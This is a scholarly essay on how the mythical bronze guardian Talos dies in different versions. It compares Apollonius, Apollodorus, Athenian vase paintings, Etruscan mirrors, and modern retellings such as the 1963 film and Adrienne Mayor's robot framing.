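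The comparison with melting lead may also fit the evil eye. Knierim connects the verb "melt" with people who pine away from love, but Greek authors also used it of the evil eye. Plutarch's dialogue uses the same verb for the victims of the Thibaeans, who "waste away". Knierim also cites a line in Theocritus's fifth *Idyll* in which a man melts with envy, where the word for envying is *baskainein*. Neither passage proves what Apollonius had in mind, because Plutarch wrote centuries later and in Theocritus the envious man melts rather than the person he envies. But they show that the verb could suit a death by the evil eye without any reference to love.

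Other details fit less well. Gaius is talking about envy, and Medea has no obvious reason to envy a man she has never met. In Democritus the images settle in the victim and stay, which suits a slow illness better than a sudden fall. The Keres also have no role in a theory of atoms, yet Medea calls on them six times before she looks at Talos. If Apollonius was using Democritus, he combined Democritus's physics with traditional magic.

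### Dickie and Powers on the theory

Dickie and Powers both discuss Democritus in connection with Medea's phantoms, but they approach the scene differently. Dickie's subtitle lists magic, atomic theory and paradoxography, the ancient practice of collecting reports of marvels. Knierim draws on his article mostly for how the evil eye works. In this account, Medea shields the crew because her look really is dangerous, and its power comes from envy and hatred, the emotions people usually thought lay behind the evil eye. The veil makes more sense the more literally one takes this physical account, because if something harmful streams from Medea's face, the men on the rowing benches are much closer to it than Talos is.

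Powers emphasizes anger more than envy, and he also stresses the scene's effect on the reader. His title pairs wonder with scientific explanation, and he argues that the episode alludes to the more terrible powers that readers knew from Euripides's *Medea*. *Medea as Internal Poet* cites Powers for the view that the narrator's outcry to Zeus is the last time he gives up his authority over the story. The narrator also says elsewhere in the fourth book that he is at a loss, and he does so more often as Medea's magic grows stronger.

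Whether Medea feels envy or anger affects how well the theory fits. Dickie can rely on the envy in the verb *megairo*, but must then explain what Medea could be envious of. Powers's reading fits the plain sense of the passage, since Apollonius mentions her anger twice in the last two lines of the spell, but Gaius's report of Democritus doesn't mention anger. In a commentary that Knierim cites, Hunter reduces the difficulty by noting that Greeks associated the evil eye with anger as well as envy. Knierim adds that Medea has no normal reason to hate Talos either, and that she summons up hatred as a weapon. That seems the best description of what Apollonius wrote, because he has her set her mind on evil before she looks at Talos. Gaius's cautious phrase about intention would then be too weak for Medea, who acts on purpose.

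The outcry raises a further problem for both of them, because it is strange that the narrator is so astonished by the evil eye if Apollonius knew a scientific explanation of it. One answer is that wonder and explanation went together more easily then than they do now. Collectors of marvels wanted facts that were both true and astonishing, and Florus, in Plutarch, begins with strange facts and then asks for their causes. Another answer is that the narrator is more frightened than puzzled. He speaks of the danger to "us", and knowing how something kills from a distance would not make it less alarming. Apollonius never names Democritus or mentions atoms, so the connection is an inference, but the phantoms and his word for them make it a good one.

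### The dispute over Medea's conduct

Scholars also disagree about whether Apollonius wanted readers to approve of the killing. Knierim sets out the two sides. Hermann Fränkel, in his notes on the poem (1968), thought that Medea acts unselfishly, making herself hate Talos briefly to help exhausted men, and that her character does not change permanently. Anatole Mori (2008) thinks she is right to act because Talos "attacked … without provocation". Paduano also judges the act favourably, though he doesn't think it was necessary.

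The opening of the scene supports them. When Talos attacks, the Argonauts badly need to land and have done nothing to him or to Crete. Medea acts only when they are giving up. Knierim points out that going elsewhere on the island would not have helped, because Talos patrols the whole coast. The wording of the spell also fits Fränkel's reading. Medea has to put herself into an evil state of mind, which suggests that it is not her usual one. In the next episode, on the small island of Anaphe, her maids laugh at the crew's poor sacrifice and trade insults with them, and Apollonius does not return to her rage.

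The opposing view starts from Talos's purpose. In Apollonius, Zeus gave him to Europa, whom he had brought to Crete, to guard the island. A. Rose (1985) argues that Talos is only doing his duty and that readers would identify with him as a victim. Barbara Pavlock (1990) calls his death a "misfortune" and Medea "destructive to society". Fantuzzi thinks Apollonius rejects her dark magic, her passions, and an attack he considers unnecessary.

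These critics can point to the narrator's horror, the death spirits and the phrase about Medea setting her mind on evil. The way Talos falls also helps their case. Homer compares dying warriors to trees that woodcutters fell, so the comparison to a pine gives Talos a hero's death. Apollonius uses the word for lead only here, and Homer uses it only once, in the *Iliad*, of a spear that bends like lead against Agamemnon's armour. The spear belongs to Iphidamas, a newly married man whom Agamemnon then kills, and Knierim thinks the echo brings out how pointless Talos's death is. A single shared word is weak evidence, even from a poet as learned as Apollonius. Sarah Cassidy draws a clearer contrast between Homer's Cyclops, who throws rocks at Odysseus out of revenge, and Talos, who throws them in defence.

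The episode in Libya, just before this scene, provides another contrast. When the Argonauts can't find their way out of the lake there, they set out an offering for the local gods. Triton, a sea god, appears as a young man, and one of the crew politely asks him for directions. He gives them and then tows the ship to the sea. On Crete, none of the Argonauts tells Talos who they are or asks him for water. The rocks he throws would make talking difficult, but Apollonius doesn't say that anyone thought of trying once the ship was out of range.

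Mori's phrase "without provocation" is therefore true from the Argonauts' point of view, but less convincing from that of Talos, who is there to stop strange ships from mooring. Rose better explains why he attacks. Medea may still have been right to respond, since a guard doing his duty can threaten the lives of people who mean no harm. It is harder to tell whether her response was necessary. Apollonius says that without her the men would have been carried away from Crete in a wretched state, but he doesn't say that they would have died, or whether they could have found water on Carpathus, which they had sighted shortly before.

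The narrator's outcry, which critics of Medea rely on most, is less clear than it first appears. He is horrified that anyone can kill from so far away, and he fears for everyone. He doesn't say that Talos deserved to live, or that the Argonauts should have gone without water. But neither he nor anyone in the crew praises Medea for saving them, and the shrine the crew builds the next morning is for Athena.

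## Drugs and a false promise of immortality in Apollodorus

In Apollonius, Medea never speaks to Talos. In the *Library* (1.9.26), Apollodorus reports one version in which she falsely promises him immortality and another in which she drugs him. Apollodorus gives each version a few words and doesn't choose between them.

In the Greek, Talos dies "deceived by Medea". Some said that she drove him mad with drugs. Others said that she promised to make him immortal and took out the nail, and that he died when all his ichor had run out. The word for "deceived" comes before both versions and applies to both, so the drugging also involves a trick. Frazer's translation makes this slightly less clear by attributing the death to Medea's "wiles". *Automates 2. Talos, le géant gardien de la Crète*, a French school handout with the Greek text, uses the more literal *trompé*, "deceived". But it translates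 the drugs as *breuvages*, or drinks, although the Greek doesn't say that Talos drank anything.

Frazer also writes that Medea made her promise "and then drew out the nail", where the Greek has only "and". The promise must have come first, since it would have been useless afterwards. But the wording doesn't show whether Medea removed the nail with Talos's permission or snatched it out while he was listening.

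### How the handbook was compiled

Medieval readers attributed the *Library* to Apollodorus of Athens, a scholar of the second century BCE. *Towards a Smart Edition of Apollodorus' Library* (Crane, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2026) rules him out because the *Library* cites a chronicle by Castor that runs to 61 or 60 BCE.

The unknown author we call Apollodorus sometimes names his sources. When the daughters of King Proetus go mad, he reports that Hesiod blamed their refusal of the rites of Dionysus, while Acusilaus, an early prose writer on myth, blamed an insult to a wooden image of Hera. Shortly before the Talos episode, he cites Apollonius for what happened to the Harpies, the winged creatures that snatched a blind seer's food. He names no source for the three versions of Talos's death he lists, and none of them includes the evil eye that Medea uses in Apollonius's poem, although he knew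 of the poem.

"Some say" can refer to a single author. Huys (1997), in *Euripides and the 'Tales from Euripides'*, gives an example from the same part of the *Library*. After Alcestis dies in place of her husband, the goddess Kore sends her back from the underworld, but "some", meaning Euripides, have Heracles rescue her. The same Greek word, *enioi*, introduces the drugging of Talos, so that version could come from a single lost poem or play, and the false promise of immortality perhaps from another.

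The author had probably not read most of the poets. Like Huys, Kenens (2012) concludes in *Greek Mythography at Work* that the author relied largely on commentaries, plot summaries and earlier handbooks. Kenens compares his account of Perseus, the hero who killed the Gorgon Medusa, with that of Pherecydes, a prose writer of the fifth century BCE. In Pherecydes, three sisters shout and beg Perseus to return the one eye and one tooth they share, while in the *Library* they simply ask for them back. The chest containing the infant Perseus washes ashore in the *Library*, whereas Pherecydes has a fisherman catch it in his nets. For Perseus's revenge on King Polydectes, the author switches without saying so to another source, possibly a lost play by Euripides.

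The Talos passage lacks lively details of this kind. The original story may well have included Medea's words and Talos's answer, and their absence from the *Library* is no evidence that it didn't.

Huys also endorses an older scholar's warning that the handbook's sources are often too mixed to separate. The Talos passage is a good example, since it gives alternative versions of his origin, his death and even his shape (some said he was a bull). Apollodorus doesn't say which of these versions belong together, and he describes the vein and the nail without attributing them to anyone. The people who said that Hephaestus gave Talos to Minos may not have been the same people who told of Medea's promise.

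The age of the promise is equally uncertain. Crane and colleagues, citing the German scholar Paul Dräger, suggest that the *Library* represents a sixth-century BCE view of myth, uninfluenced by the tragedians or Apollonius. That is hard to accept without qualification for the voyage of the *Argo*, because the author cites Apollonius there. But he often departs from Apollonius, for instance by putting the island of Anaphe before Crete instead of after it. He evidently used at least one other account of the voyage, and nobody knows how old it was. Evidence from Sophocles and the vases suggests that the nail may go back to the fifth century BCE, but this doesn't date the promise.

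### What Apollodorus leaves unsaid

When the scene begins, Talos is throwing stones at the *Argo*. In the version where Medea promises him immortality, she is at his ankle by the end, and Apollodorus doesn't explain how she got there. She might have called to him from the ship until he stopped throwing, or landed elsewhere and walked up to him.

Apollodorus doesn't report Talos's reply. "Deceived" implies that Talos believed something false, presumably the promise of immortality, but in this account he never asks for immortality or shows any fear of death. Apollodorus also doesn't say whether Talos knew what the nail was for, or how Medea found out.

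Apollodorus's few words fit two different scenes. Medea may have told Talos that removing the nail was the treatment, in which case he let her do it. Or her promise may only have let her get close and kept him still, so that she could pull out the nail without asking. The first makes the better story and is closer to how she later disposes of King Pelias, but Talos's consent is only a natural guess.

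### The daughters of Pelias

After Crete, the *Argo* stops at Aegina for water, then ends its voyage at Iolcus. Pelias, the king who sent Jason for the fleece, no longer expects the Argonauts to return and has turned on Jason's family. Jason's father, Aeson, asks to be allowed to take his own life and drinks bull's blood, which the ancients thought was poisonous. Jason's mother hangs herself, and Pelias kills their infant son. Jason hands over the fleece, waits for an opportunity, and asks Medea to find a way to punish Pelias.

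In the next chapter of Apollodorus (1.9.27), Medea goes to the palace and persuades Pelias's daughters to cut up their father and boil him, promising to make him young again with her drugs. To win their confidence, she cuts up a ram and boils it, and it becomes a lamb. The daughters believe her and do the same to Pelias. His son Acastus buries what is left and drives Jason and Medea out of Iolcus.

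| | Talos (1.9.26) | Pelias (1.9.27) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Medea will make Talos immortal | Medea will make Pelias young again |
| Proof offered | None reported | She turns a ram into a lamb |
| Who is deceived | Talos | The daughters of Pelias |
| Do they believe her? | Implied by "deceived" | Yes, he says so |
| Who does the killing | Medea, by drawing out the nail | The daughters, by cutting up and boiling their father |

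In both stories Medea offers to defeat age or death, and the supposed treatment kills. But Talos believes her and dies himself, while the daughters of Pelias believe her and act on their father's behalf. Apollodorus doesn't say what Pelias knew, but at least one painter imagined him watching Medea's demonstration. On a vase that Frazer describes, the white-haired king looks on expectantly as the ram comes out of the cauldron.

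Medea also takes a more direct part in killing Talos. She leaves Pelias's daughters to cut up their father, but she draws out Talos's nail herself, and Apollodorus doesn't mention Talos helping her.

In the *Library*, Medea turns a ram into a lamb, which gives Pelias's daughters good reason to believe her. She has the power she claims and lies only about how she means to use it. In the version by Diodorus Siculus, a historian of the first century BCE, she produces only the figure of a lamb, so the proof is also a fraud. The *Library* mentions no such demonstration for Talos. The original story may have had none, or somebody may have cut it while shortening the story.

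If either trick was copied from the other, the copy is more likely to be the promise to Talos, which appears only in one sentence of the *Library*, whereas the Pelias story appears on vases and in many other authors. The two stories are close together in the *Library* because Crete comes near the end of the voyage, so their position reveals little about their origins. Huys lists the Pelias episode, but not the death of Talos, among passages that may go back to a summary of a Euripidean tragedy, in this case the lost *Daughters of Pelias*. None of the twenty verbal parallels Huys then examines comes from the Pelias episode.

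### Medea's successful renewals

Medea's promises are believable partly because she keeps them in other stories. An ancient introduction to Euripides's *Medea*, translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Rejuvenate This* (2017), collects several examples. The *Nostoi*, a lost epic about the heroes' return from Troy, told how she used many drugs and a golden cauldron to make Aeson young again. Pherecydes and Simonides wrote that she rejuvenated Jason, and Aeschylus wrote that she rejuvenated the nurses of Dionysus and their husbands.

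These successes don't fit the story in Apollodorus, where Aeson is dead before Medea reaches Iolcus. Even in the other versions, Medea meets Aeson only after the voyage, when Talos is already dead, so Aeson's renewal can't be the reason Talos trusted her. But it helps explain why a Greek audience would have found the promise plausible, since they already knew Medea as someone who could reverse old age.

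The Roman poet Ovid, writing around the start of the first century CE, describes a treatment much more like what Medea does to Talos. According to Frazer's notes, Ovid's Medea drains the old blood from Aeson's body and replaces it with a magic brew, rather than boiling him. She later tells the daughters of Pelias about this to raise their hopes. If Medea described such a treatment to Talos, he could have mistaken the draining of his ichor for the first half of a cure, which would explain why he let her remove the nail, if he did. This is speculation, because Frazer mentions Ovid's version only in connection with Pelias, and the *Library* has nothing about refilling the vein.

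Medea also promises Talos more than she gives Aeson or Jason, who become young again but not immortal. In the one story where she does try to make someone immortal, told by the early poet Eumelus, she buries her children in the temple of Hera, believing that this will make them live for ever, and they die.

The same introduction to Euripides contains another killing by deception. Staphylus, an ancient writer whose work is lost, said that Medea told Jason to lie down under the *Argo* when the old ship was about to fall apart, and part of it fell on him and killed him. Like Talos, Jason dies because he believes Medea, but she doesn't have to touch him.

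Some Greeks denied that Medea had made anyone young again. In a passage translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Medea’s Magic Was Really a Spa Treatment* (2017), Palaephatus, who looked for ordinary events behind the myths, insists that everyone she boiled died. In his view, she had discovered the benefits of hot baths and a dye that turned old men's white hair dark again. He assumes his readers knew Medea as a woman who could make people young.

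### The drugs

The drug version requires no such reputation. Medea doesn't have to offer Talos anything he wants, because the drugs disable his mind, whereas the promise works only if he understands and believes it. She also uses drugs to put the dragon guarding the fleece to sleep. The word "deceived" may refer to how she got Talos to take the drugs.

In Apollodorus, Medea usually relies on drugs. She gives Jason one to rub on his body and weapons, which protects him from fire and iron for a day. Later she sends a poisoned robe to the woman Jason leaves her for. Apollodorus doesn't say whether she gave Talos a drink, an ointment or something else, how it affected a body of bronze, or how the madness killed him. Talos might have injured himself or fallen from the cliffs, but the nail and the ichor appear only in the version in which Medea promises him immortality.

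The drug version could be a garbled summary of Apollonius. In his poem, Medea bewitches Talos's eyes, and Apollonius calls her "of the many drugs" at the moment Talos gives way. The Greek word *pharmakon* can mean a charm as well as a drug, so someone shortening the poem might have turned the spell into drugs that drove Talos mad. In his notes, Frazer describes the drug version as death by Medea's "spells".

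The same note contains evidence against this explanation. Frazer connects the drug version with a vase painting in which Medea stands near the dying Talos and seems to be taking herbs from a basket. The vase is more than a century older than Apollonius's poem. If Frazer is right about the herbs, drugs were already part of the story, and Apollonius may have replaced them with the evil eye.

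## The arrow of Poeas and the vase paintings

Apollodorus gives the shortest account of Talos's death last. Some said that Poeas killed him by shooting him in the ankle. Poeas was an Argonaut, and Brouwers describes him as a friend of Heracles. Poeas's son was Philoctetes, the archer whose bow the Greeks needed to capture Troy.

This version needs only a marksman and a weak point. Medea plays no part, and nobody casts a spell or tells a lie. Talos doesn't have to see, want or believe anything, so the shot would work as well on a creature without a mind. Poeas doesn't need to get close to him, since a bow should reach further than a thrown rock.

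Apollodorus doesn't explain whether the arrow knocks the nail out or goes in beside it. Agatharchides, a Greek geographer of the second century BCE, said that Talos alone among living things had his life in his ankle. Cook quotes the line in *Talos in Crete*, another part of his study of Zeus. It suits an archer better, because a hit to the ankle would be enough to kill Talos, without a vein or a nail. But the line doesn't name a killer, so it isn't evidence that Agatharchides knew about Poeas.

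Few ancient authors give Poeas this role. Besides Apollodorus, Cook cites only Zenobius. Apollonius leaves Poeas out of the list of Argonauts in his first book.

### Three vases from Athens

The three Athenian vases that may show Talos's death are kraters, large bowls for mixing wine and water. The painters used the red-figure technique, in which the figures keep the colour of the clay and the background is black.

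| Found at | Date | Museum | What happens at the ankle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruvo | About 400 BCE | Museo Jatta, Ruvo di Puglia | Nobody touches it |
| Spina | About 400 BCE | Museo Nazionale di Spina, Ferrara | The feet are missing; Medea crouches nearby with a blade |
| Montesarchio | 450–400 BCE | Museo del Sannio Caudino, Montesarchio | A kneeling youth works on it with a tool |

On the krater from Ruvo, in south-eastern Italy, Talos falls backwards into the arms of Castor and Pollux, the twin brothers who sailed on the *Argo*. His body is white. In *The Talos Painter* (2014–2015), a Greek-language study of the artist, Apostolos Thanos explains that the painter put a yellowish wash over white paint to suggest bronze. A soldier's metal breastplate is painted the same way on fragments of another vase, which Thanos attributes to the same artist. The white therefore represents metal rather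 than a dying man's pallor. Apart from his colour, Talos has an ordinary human body. Thanos describes how carefully the artist drew Talos's collarbones, chest and stomach muscles, and navel.

Medea stands on the left in a richly patterned dress, holding a bowl and looking across at Talos. Behind her, Zetes and Calais, the sons of the north wind, sit aboard the *Argo*, and another Argonaut is on the ship's ladder. The sea god Poseidon and his wife Amphitrite watch from the upper right. Below them a woman runs away. Some scholars identify her as Europa and others as a personification of Crete. Theoi's *Argonauts & Giant Talos* describes both twins as mounted on horses and grasping Talos by the arms.

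This picture doesn't show what killed Talos. Medea's bowl, which Frazer took for a basket of herbs, might hold a drug, but the painter doesn't show her using it on him.

Mayor dates this krater to about 425 BCE, which is probably too early. CARC (the Classical Art Research Centre in Oxford), Theoi and Brouwers all date it to about 400 to 390. Thanos places the artist's career in the last decades of the fifth century and the early fourth, and thinks he probably trained in the workshop of the Meidias Painter, a leading Athenian artist of the time. The krater could therefore be somewhat earlier, but "about 400" is the safest short description.

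The vase from Spina, a port near the mouth of the Po, is only a fragment. The main record, CARC's *217532, ATHENIAN, Ferrara, Museo Nazionale di Spina, 3092*, dates it to 425 to 375 BCE and also, more narrowly, to the late fifth century. Talos is again white and again falls back between two men, who here wear patterned tunics, cloaks and boots. The record quotes John Beazley, the scholar who attributed thousands of Athenian vases to individual painters. He thought this Talos repeated the figure on the Ruvo vase, but that a different artist painted it.

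The last letters of a woman's name, "-deia", are at the far left, level with Pollux's knees. Scholars complete the name as Medea. Little of her figure survives, but she is crouching with a blade in one hand and the other holding a box on her knee. The first publication, in 1927, retouched its photograph to bring out the letters. CARC still gives the same reading, and no other woman with a name ending in "-deia" is likely in this scene.

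Mayor describes Medea on this fragment as holding a tool, ready to remove the bolt, but the surviving piece doesn't show that much. Talos's feet have broken away, so no bolt is visible, and a blade is better for cutting than for pulling. The painter may have imagined Medea opening the vein with a knife, perhaps after using a drug from the box.

The krater from Montesarchio, near Benevento, is the only one that shows somebody working on the ankle. A bearded man, a little larger than the others, falls to the right into the arms of two young men. On the left, a kneeling youth holds a tool against a small round object on the man's ankle. A woman with a bowl bends towards the youth from behind, and a second woman stands behind her. A small, bearded, winged figure hovers beside the ankle and gestures towards it. If the falling man is Talos, the round object is very probably the nail.

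Mayor dates this vase to about 450 BCE in her text but to 450–400 in her caption. Mythopedia, an online encyclopedia of myth, also gives 450–400. The wider range is safer, but it means the Montesarchio vase may not be the oldest of the three.

Robertson wrote in 1977 that the vase was in Salerno, while Mayor places it in the Museo Archeologico del Sannio Caudino. Both can be right, because the vase could have moved later. CARC lists another krater from Montesarchio that went from Salerno to the Museo del Sannio in Benevento, a different museum with a similar name. EPT Benevento's *Description of the museum* confirms that the Sannio Caudino museum is in Montesarchio itself, so the vase is now back in the town where it was found.

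### Talos or Philoctetes?

In 1972 Danielle Gourevitch, a historian of medicine, became the first scholar to discuss the Montesarchio picture, which she included in an article on pictures of the treatment of Philoctetes. A snake bit Philoctetes in the foot on the way to Troy, and the Greeks left him on the island of Lemnos because his wound wouldn't heal. In 1973 Albin Lesky republished the vase and argued that it showed the death of Talos. The excavator, G. d'Henry, then published it officially for the first time and again identified the subject as Philoctetes. Philoctetes happens to be the son of Poeas, who shot Talos in one version of the myth.

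The medical reading is reasonable if one looks at this vase alone. A man has something wrong with his foot, a youth treats it with an instrument, and a woman stands ready with a bowl. No painted names identify the figures.

The other two vases greatly strengthen Lesky's reading. In all three pictures, two young men support a figure who is falling backwards. The Spina fragment also shows a woman named Medea crouching near his legs with equipment in her hands. Robertson sided with Lesky, although he knew the Montesarchio vase only from publications. None of them showed the back of the vase, but he thought it was unlikely to matter.

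The winged figure also suggests that the scene shows Talos. If the figure is Death, he has no obvious place beside Philoctetes, who survives his wound and goes on to fight at Troy.

That identification is disputed. On the Spina fragment, a similar small winged figure stretches out his arms towards the lower leg, and CARC's record lists him as Eros, the god of love. Some scholars who agree have taken the woman beside him for Aphrodite, while CARC tentatively suggests Athena. Robertson preferred Death. The figure's beard on the Montesarchio vase supports his view, because Greek artists normally painted Eros as a boy or a beardless youth. CARC's bibliography for the fragment also includes a book about pictures of Thanatos, the Greek personification of death.

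Robertson's comparisons raise a third possibility. He cites several vases that show a winged figure of Sleep, including one where Theseus abandons Ariadne and a group where Heracles attacks the giant Alcyoneus. Sleep and Death were brothers, and artists sometimes painted them together carrying a dead warrior. Sleep would suit a story in which Medea drugs Talos or lulls him, as she does the serpent that guards the fleece. Death fits better with a man collapsing while somebody opens his ankle, but he would suit every version of the story equally well. If Robertson is right, the figure shows what is happening to Talos but not how Medea caused it.

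The kneeling youth is harder to name. Mayor calls him Jason, and Mythopedia says "perhaps Jason". Jason is a sensible guess, since he leads the expedition and is Medea's husband, but nothing the youth wears or carries identifies him. He is unlikely to be Poeas, because he has a hand tool and no bow.

The man on the Montesarchio vase, whoever he is, draws out the nail while the woman who is probably Medea stands behind him. No surviving text describes a man doing this, and in Apollodorus Medea draws out the nail herself. Castor and Pollux hold Talos on the Ruvo vase, and probably on the other two, though no surviving text gives them a part in his death. The painters evidently knew a version in which several Argonauts killed him together.

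It is less clear how much force they used. Mythopedia infers from the pictures that Medea dazed Talos with her spells so that the heroes could overpower him, but the same pose could also show the twins only catching a man who is already dying.

### Which version is oldest?

The vases show that Medea was involved in Talos's death more than a century before Apollonius wrote. This doesn't depend on Lesky, because her name is written on the Spina fragment. The evidence for the weak ankle is almost as strong. If the Montesarchio picture shows Talos, the weak ankle was already part of his story in the second half of the fifth century BCE. If it shows Philoctetes, the ancient note about the fated bolt in Sophocles's play is still evidence for the weak point in that century.

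But the three pictures may not be independent evidence. The Spina painter repeated the Ruvo Talos or copied the same model. Thanos thinks the Ruvo artist borrowed from large-scale paintings, because he set his figures at different levels, suggested a landscape and used shading. Robertson points out that Athenian artists after the Peloponnesian War, which ended in 404 BCE, often looked back to works from the mid-fifth century. All three vases could derive from a famous painting of that period that is now lost.

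Sophocles's *Daedalus* is another possible source. Thanos reports Antonis Kotsonas's suggestion that it inspired the Ruvo vase. The play was probably a satyr drama, and the neck of the vase has satyrs on it, but this is weak support because satyrs were a favourite subject of painters at the time. If Kotsonas is right, the Ruvo picture and the note on Sophocles both go back to the same play.

The pictures help less with the four deaths in the texts. Medea's bowl and box make it plausible that drugs were part of the story by about 400. The evil eye is harder to identify, because a painter could show Medea looking at Talos without meaning that her look is killing him. In the story behind the Montesarchio vase, Medea may have told Talos that the youth was about to make him immortal, but the painter could have shown this only by writing her words beside her. This promise may therefore be as old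 as the vases, or somebody may have added it centuries later.

Etruscan art may preserve a version without Medea. Robertson discusses several engraved bronze mirrors from Etruria, in central Italy, on which two men seize a third. On one, the attackers' names are Etruscan forms of Castor and Pollux. On another, they take hold of a man called Chaluchasu while Athena and Turan, the Etruscan Aphrodite, look on. Theodor Panofka suggested in 1846 that "Chaluchasu" comes from the Greek word for bronze and refers to Talos, and Robertson thinks the mirrors probably show Talos's story.

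The attackers on two other mirrors have beards and wings. Ludwig Curtius took them to be Zetes and Calais, and supposed that in one version of the myth they, rather than Castor and Pollux, captured Talos.

Beazley was more cautious. He connected the mirrors with an Etruscan vase from fairly early in the fifth century, but didn't suggest that any of them showed Talos. If Panofka was right about the name and Beazley about the connection, that vase would show two strong men overpowering Talos and would be older than all three Athenian vases. Both the name and the connection are uncertain, and Medea's absence proves little, because a round mirror with three or four figures has no room for a whole crew.

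Coins from Crete show Talos as the island's defender. *Talos in Crete* describes silver coins, struck by the city of Phaistos in the fourth century BCE, that show him as a winged young man hurling one stone and holding another ready. The city's bronze coins of the next century show him in a similar pose. These coins therefore give no evidence of how he died.

The *Orphic Argonautica*, which Orpheus narrates, is the latest account of any length. It is too late and too short to show which version of Talos's death came first, with only three lines on him (1358–1360) where Apollonius has fifty-one. Judging from the line numbers in Frazer's notes, the poem goes directly from Talos to the island of Anaphe, which is Apollonius's order and the reverse of Apollodorus's.

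Colavito argues that Medea tends to take over deeds that earlier storytellers gave to other people. If that pattern holds here, Poeas was the original killer. Talos has ichor in his veins, and Colavito believes he was once a sun god. In his view, later Greeks would have been uncomfortable with a hero killing a divine being, so they gave the deed to Medea, who could take the blame.

Some evidence favours this. The arrow is the simplest of the deaths, and it makes sense without Medea. Heroes with arrows in their ankles were also an old subject, as the lost sixth-century painting of Achilles shows. The serpent that guards the fleece offers a parallel for the change Colavito proposes. Jason kills it in a poem Pindar wrote in 462 BCE, while Medea puts it to sleep in Apollonius and Apollodorus.

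But the pattern isn't consistent. In Euripides's *Medea*, first performed in 431 BCE, Medea has killed her brother, but in Apollonius, almost two centuries later, Jason kills him. In this case, the killing moved from Medea to a hero, the opposite of what Colavito's argument requires.

His explanation also conflicts with his view that the weak ankle is a late borrowing from Achilles. In the only story we have about Poeas, he shoots Talos in the ankle. If the weak ankle is late, so is this story, unless there was an older version in which Poeas hit Talos somewhere else, and we have no evidence of one.

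The vases also count against the religious motive. The Ruvo painter included respectable heroes in the killing. He shows Castor and Pollux, heroes whom Greeks worshipped as gods, holding Talos as he dies, while Poseidon and Amphitrite look on. He also put Medea in the same picture, several centuries before the first known mention of Poeas.

Colavito could still be right, because a late handbook can preserve an early story, and his claim is only conditional. But on the surviving evidence, the version most likely to be old is one in which Medea and several Argonauts bring Talos down together, though no author tells it in full. The arrow first appears in Apollodorus, in the same sentences as the promise of immortality, and nothing shows which of the two is older.

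## How modern retellings combined the versions

Many people today know a story in which Medea persuades Talos, a giant robot, to give up a bolt in his ankle. No ancient author tells this story. Most of its parts are ancient, but modern writers joined them and described them in terms of the machines of their own time.

### Tenn's power cable and fuse

In December 1958 *Popular Electronics*, an American magazine for hobbyists, published a short history of robots by the science fiction writer William Tenn. Mayor quotes his remarks on Talos in her essay *The Bronze Robot of Ancient Greek Myth and His Afterlife* (2019). Tenn described a single vessel running from Talos's neck to his ankle, sealed by a large bronze pin, and compared these to a "main power cable" and "a fuse". He also called Talos a "Weapons Alert System and Guided Missile in one package".

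Tenn's description follows Apollodorus, who has a nail in the vein, rather than Apollonius, who has a membrane over it. A membrane would not suggest a fuse. The nail does resemble one in that Talos dies when Medea takes it out, just as a machine stops when its fuse is removed. Otherwise the two are not much alike, because a fuse carries current and melts when there is too much of it, while the nail only keeps the ichor in.

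Talos was already the name of an automatic weapon when Tenn wrote. According to Mayor, the US Navy approved the name for a new guided missile in 1948, with the myth in mind, and its ships began to carry the missile in 1958.

William Smith's *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman Biography and Mythology* (1890) combined sources before Tenn did. Its Talos makes himself red-hot and embraces strangers, as in the tradition about Simonides, and has Apollodorus's single vein. The entry moves the nail to the top of the vein. But it gives separate accounts of his death, in which Medea either drives him mad or, "according to others", pretends that she will make him immortal.

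### Jason opens the heel

The film *Jason and the Argonauts* (1963) changed how Talos dies. *Myth and the Fantastic*, a chapter in *Classics on Screen*, describes the scene. Talos is one of several giant statues the gods forged, and he stands on the Isle of Bronze instead of Crete. He comes to life when Hercules steals a brooch pin the size of a spear from the gods' treasure house. He blocks the harbour and wrecks the ship. Jason calls on the goddess Hera, who tells him about a plug in the statue's heel. The Argonauts lure Talos into position, Jason unscrews the plug, and molten metal pours onto the sand. As Talos falls, he crushes Hercules's young companion Hylas.

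Medea has no part in this. The film moves the episode from the voyage home to the voyage out, and the Argonauts don't meet her until they rescue her from a shipwreck shortly before they reach Colchis. Nobody bewitches or drugs Talos, or promises him anything.

The plug probably comes from the nail in Apollodorus, moved from the ankle to the heel. The molten metal looks like Apollonius's comparison of the ichor to melted lead, taken literally. Talos's height, more than 100 feet on screen, and his pose astride the harbour come from popular ideas about the Colossus of Rhodes, an ancient bronze statue of the sun god. The film's animator, Ray Harryhausen, named the Colossus as an inspiration. He also made Talos's movements "deliberately stiff and mechanical". *Myth and the Fantastic* connects these movements and the creaking sound effects with modern fears of robots, although in the plot Talos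 is a statue that comes to life.

Jason's part in the killing closely resembles the scene on the vase from Montesarchio, where a kneeling youth works on a man's ankle with a tool. The film-makers are unlikely to have known it, because nobody identified the man as Talos in print until a decade after the film came out. The script probably made the change because its Jason is a conventional hero who defeats the monster himself, whereas Apollonius's Jason relies heavily on Medea's magic.

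### Mayor's bargain

Mayor names the bronze Talos of this film among the inspirations for her book *Gods and Robots* (2018), and in her acknowledgements she recalls how much she and her brother enjoyed watching the film. She had published work on Talos on a history of science website in 2012, and in 2016 the editors of the magazine *Aeon* invited her to write about Greek myths of artificial life. In 2017 she gave a public lecture in Chicago called "The Robot and the Witch", which is also the title of the book's first chapter.

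She tells the combined story most simply in a short animated film for the education channel TED-Ed, which has a transcript on Amara. Hephaestus builds Talos to defend Crete for King Minos. When the Argonauts arrive, Medea notices a bolt shining on his ankle and offers to make him immortal in exchange for removing it. Talos, who doesn't know he is a machine, is "human enough to long for eternal life" and agrees. Medea mutters incantations while Jason takes out the bolt. The ichor runs out like molten lead, and Talos crashes to the ground.

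Mayor's essays change some details. In her 2019 essay, Medea already understands how Talos's body works and guesses that he might have human desires. In *The Ancient Forerunner of AI* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023), Talos is also afraid of death, and Medea and Jason unseal the bolt together.

The parts of this story come from the following places:

| Element of the retelling | Origin |
|---|---|
| Hephaestus provides Talos for Minos | Apollodorus, as one of two accounts of where Talos came from |
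| Talos burns people against his chest | The story attributed to Simonides, in later summaries |
| He has one vein, closed with a nail | Apollodorus |
| Medea notices the nail, or already knows how his body works | Added |
| She guesses that he has human wishes | Added |
| She promises to make him immortal | Apollodorus |
| He must let her remove the nail, and he agrees | Added; Apollodorus says only that she deceived him |
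| He fears death and does not know what he is | Added |
| Medea chants | Apollonius, where she sings to the spirits of death |
| Jason removes the nail | The Montesarchio vase, if the youth is Jason; also the 1963 film |
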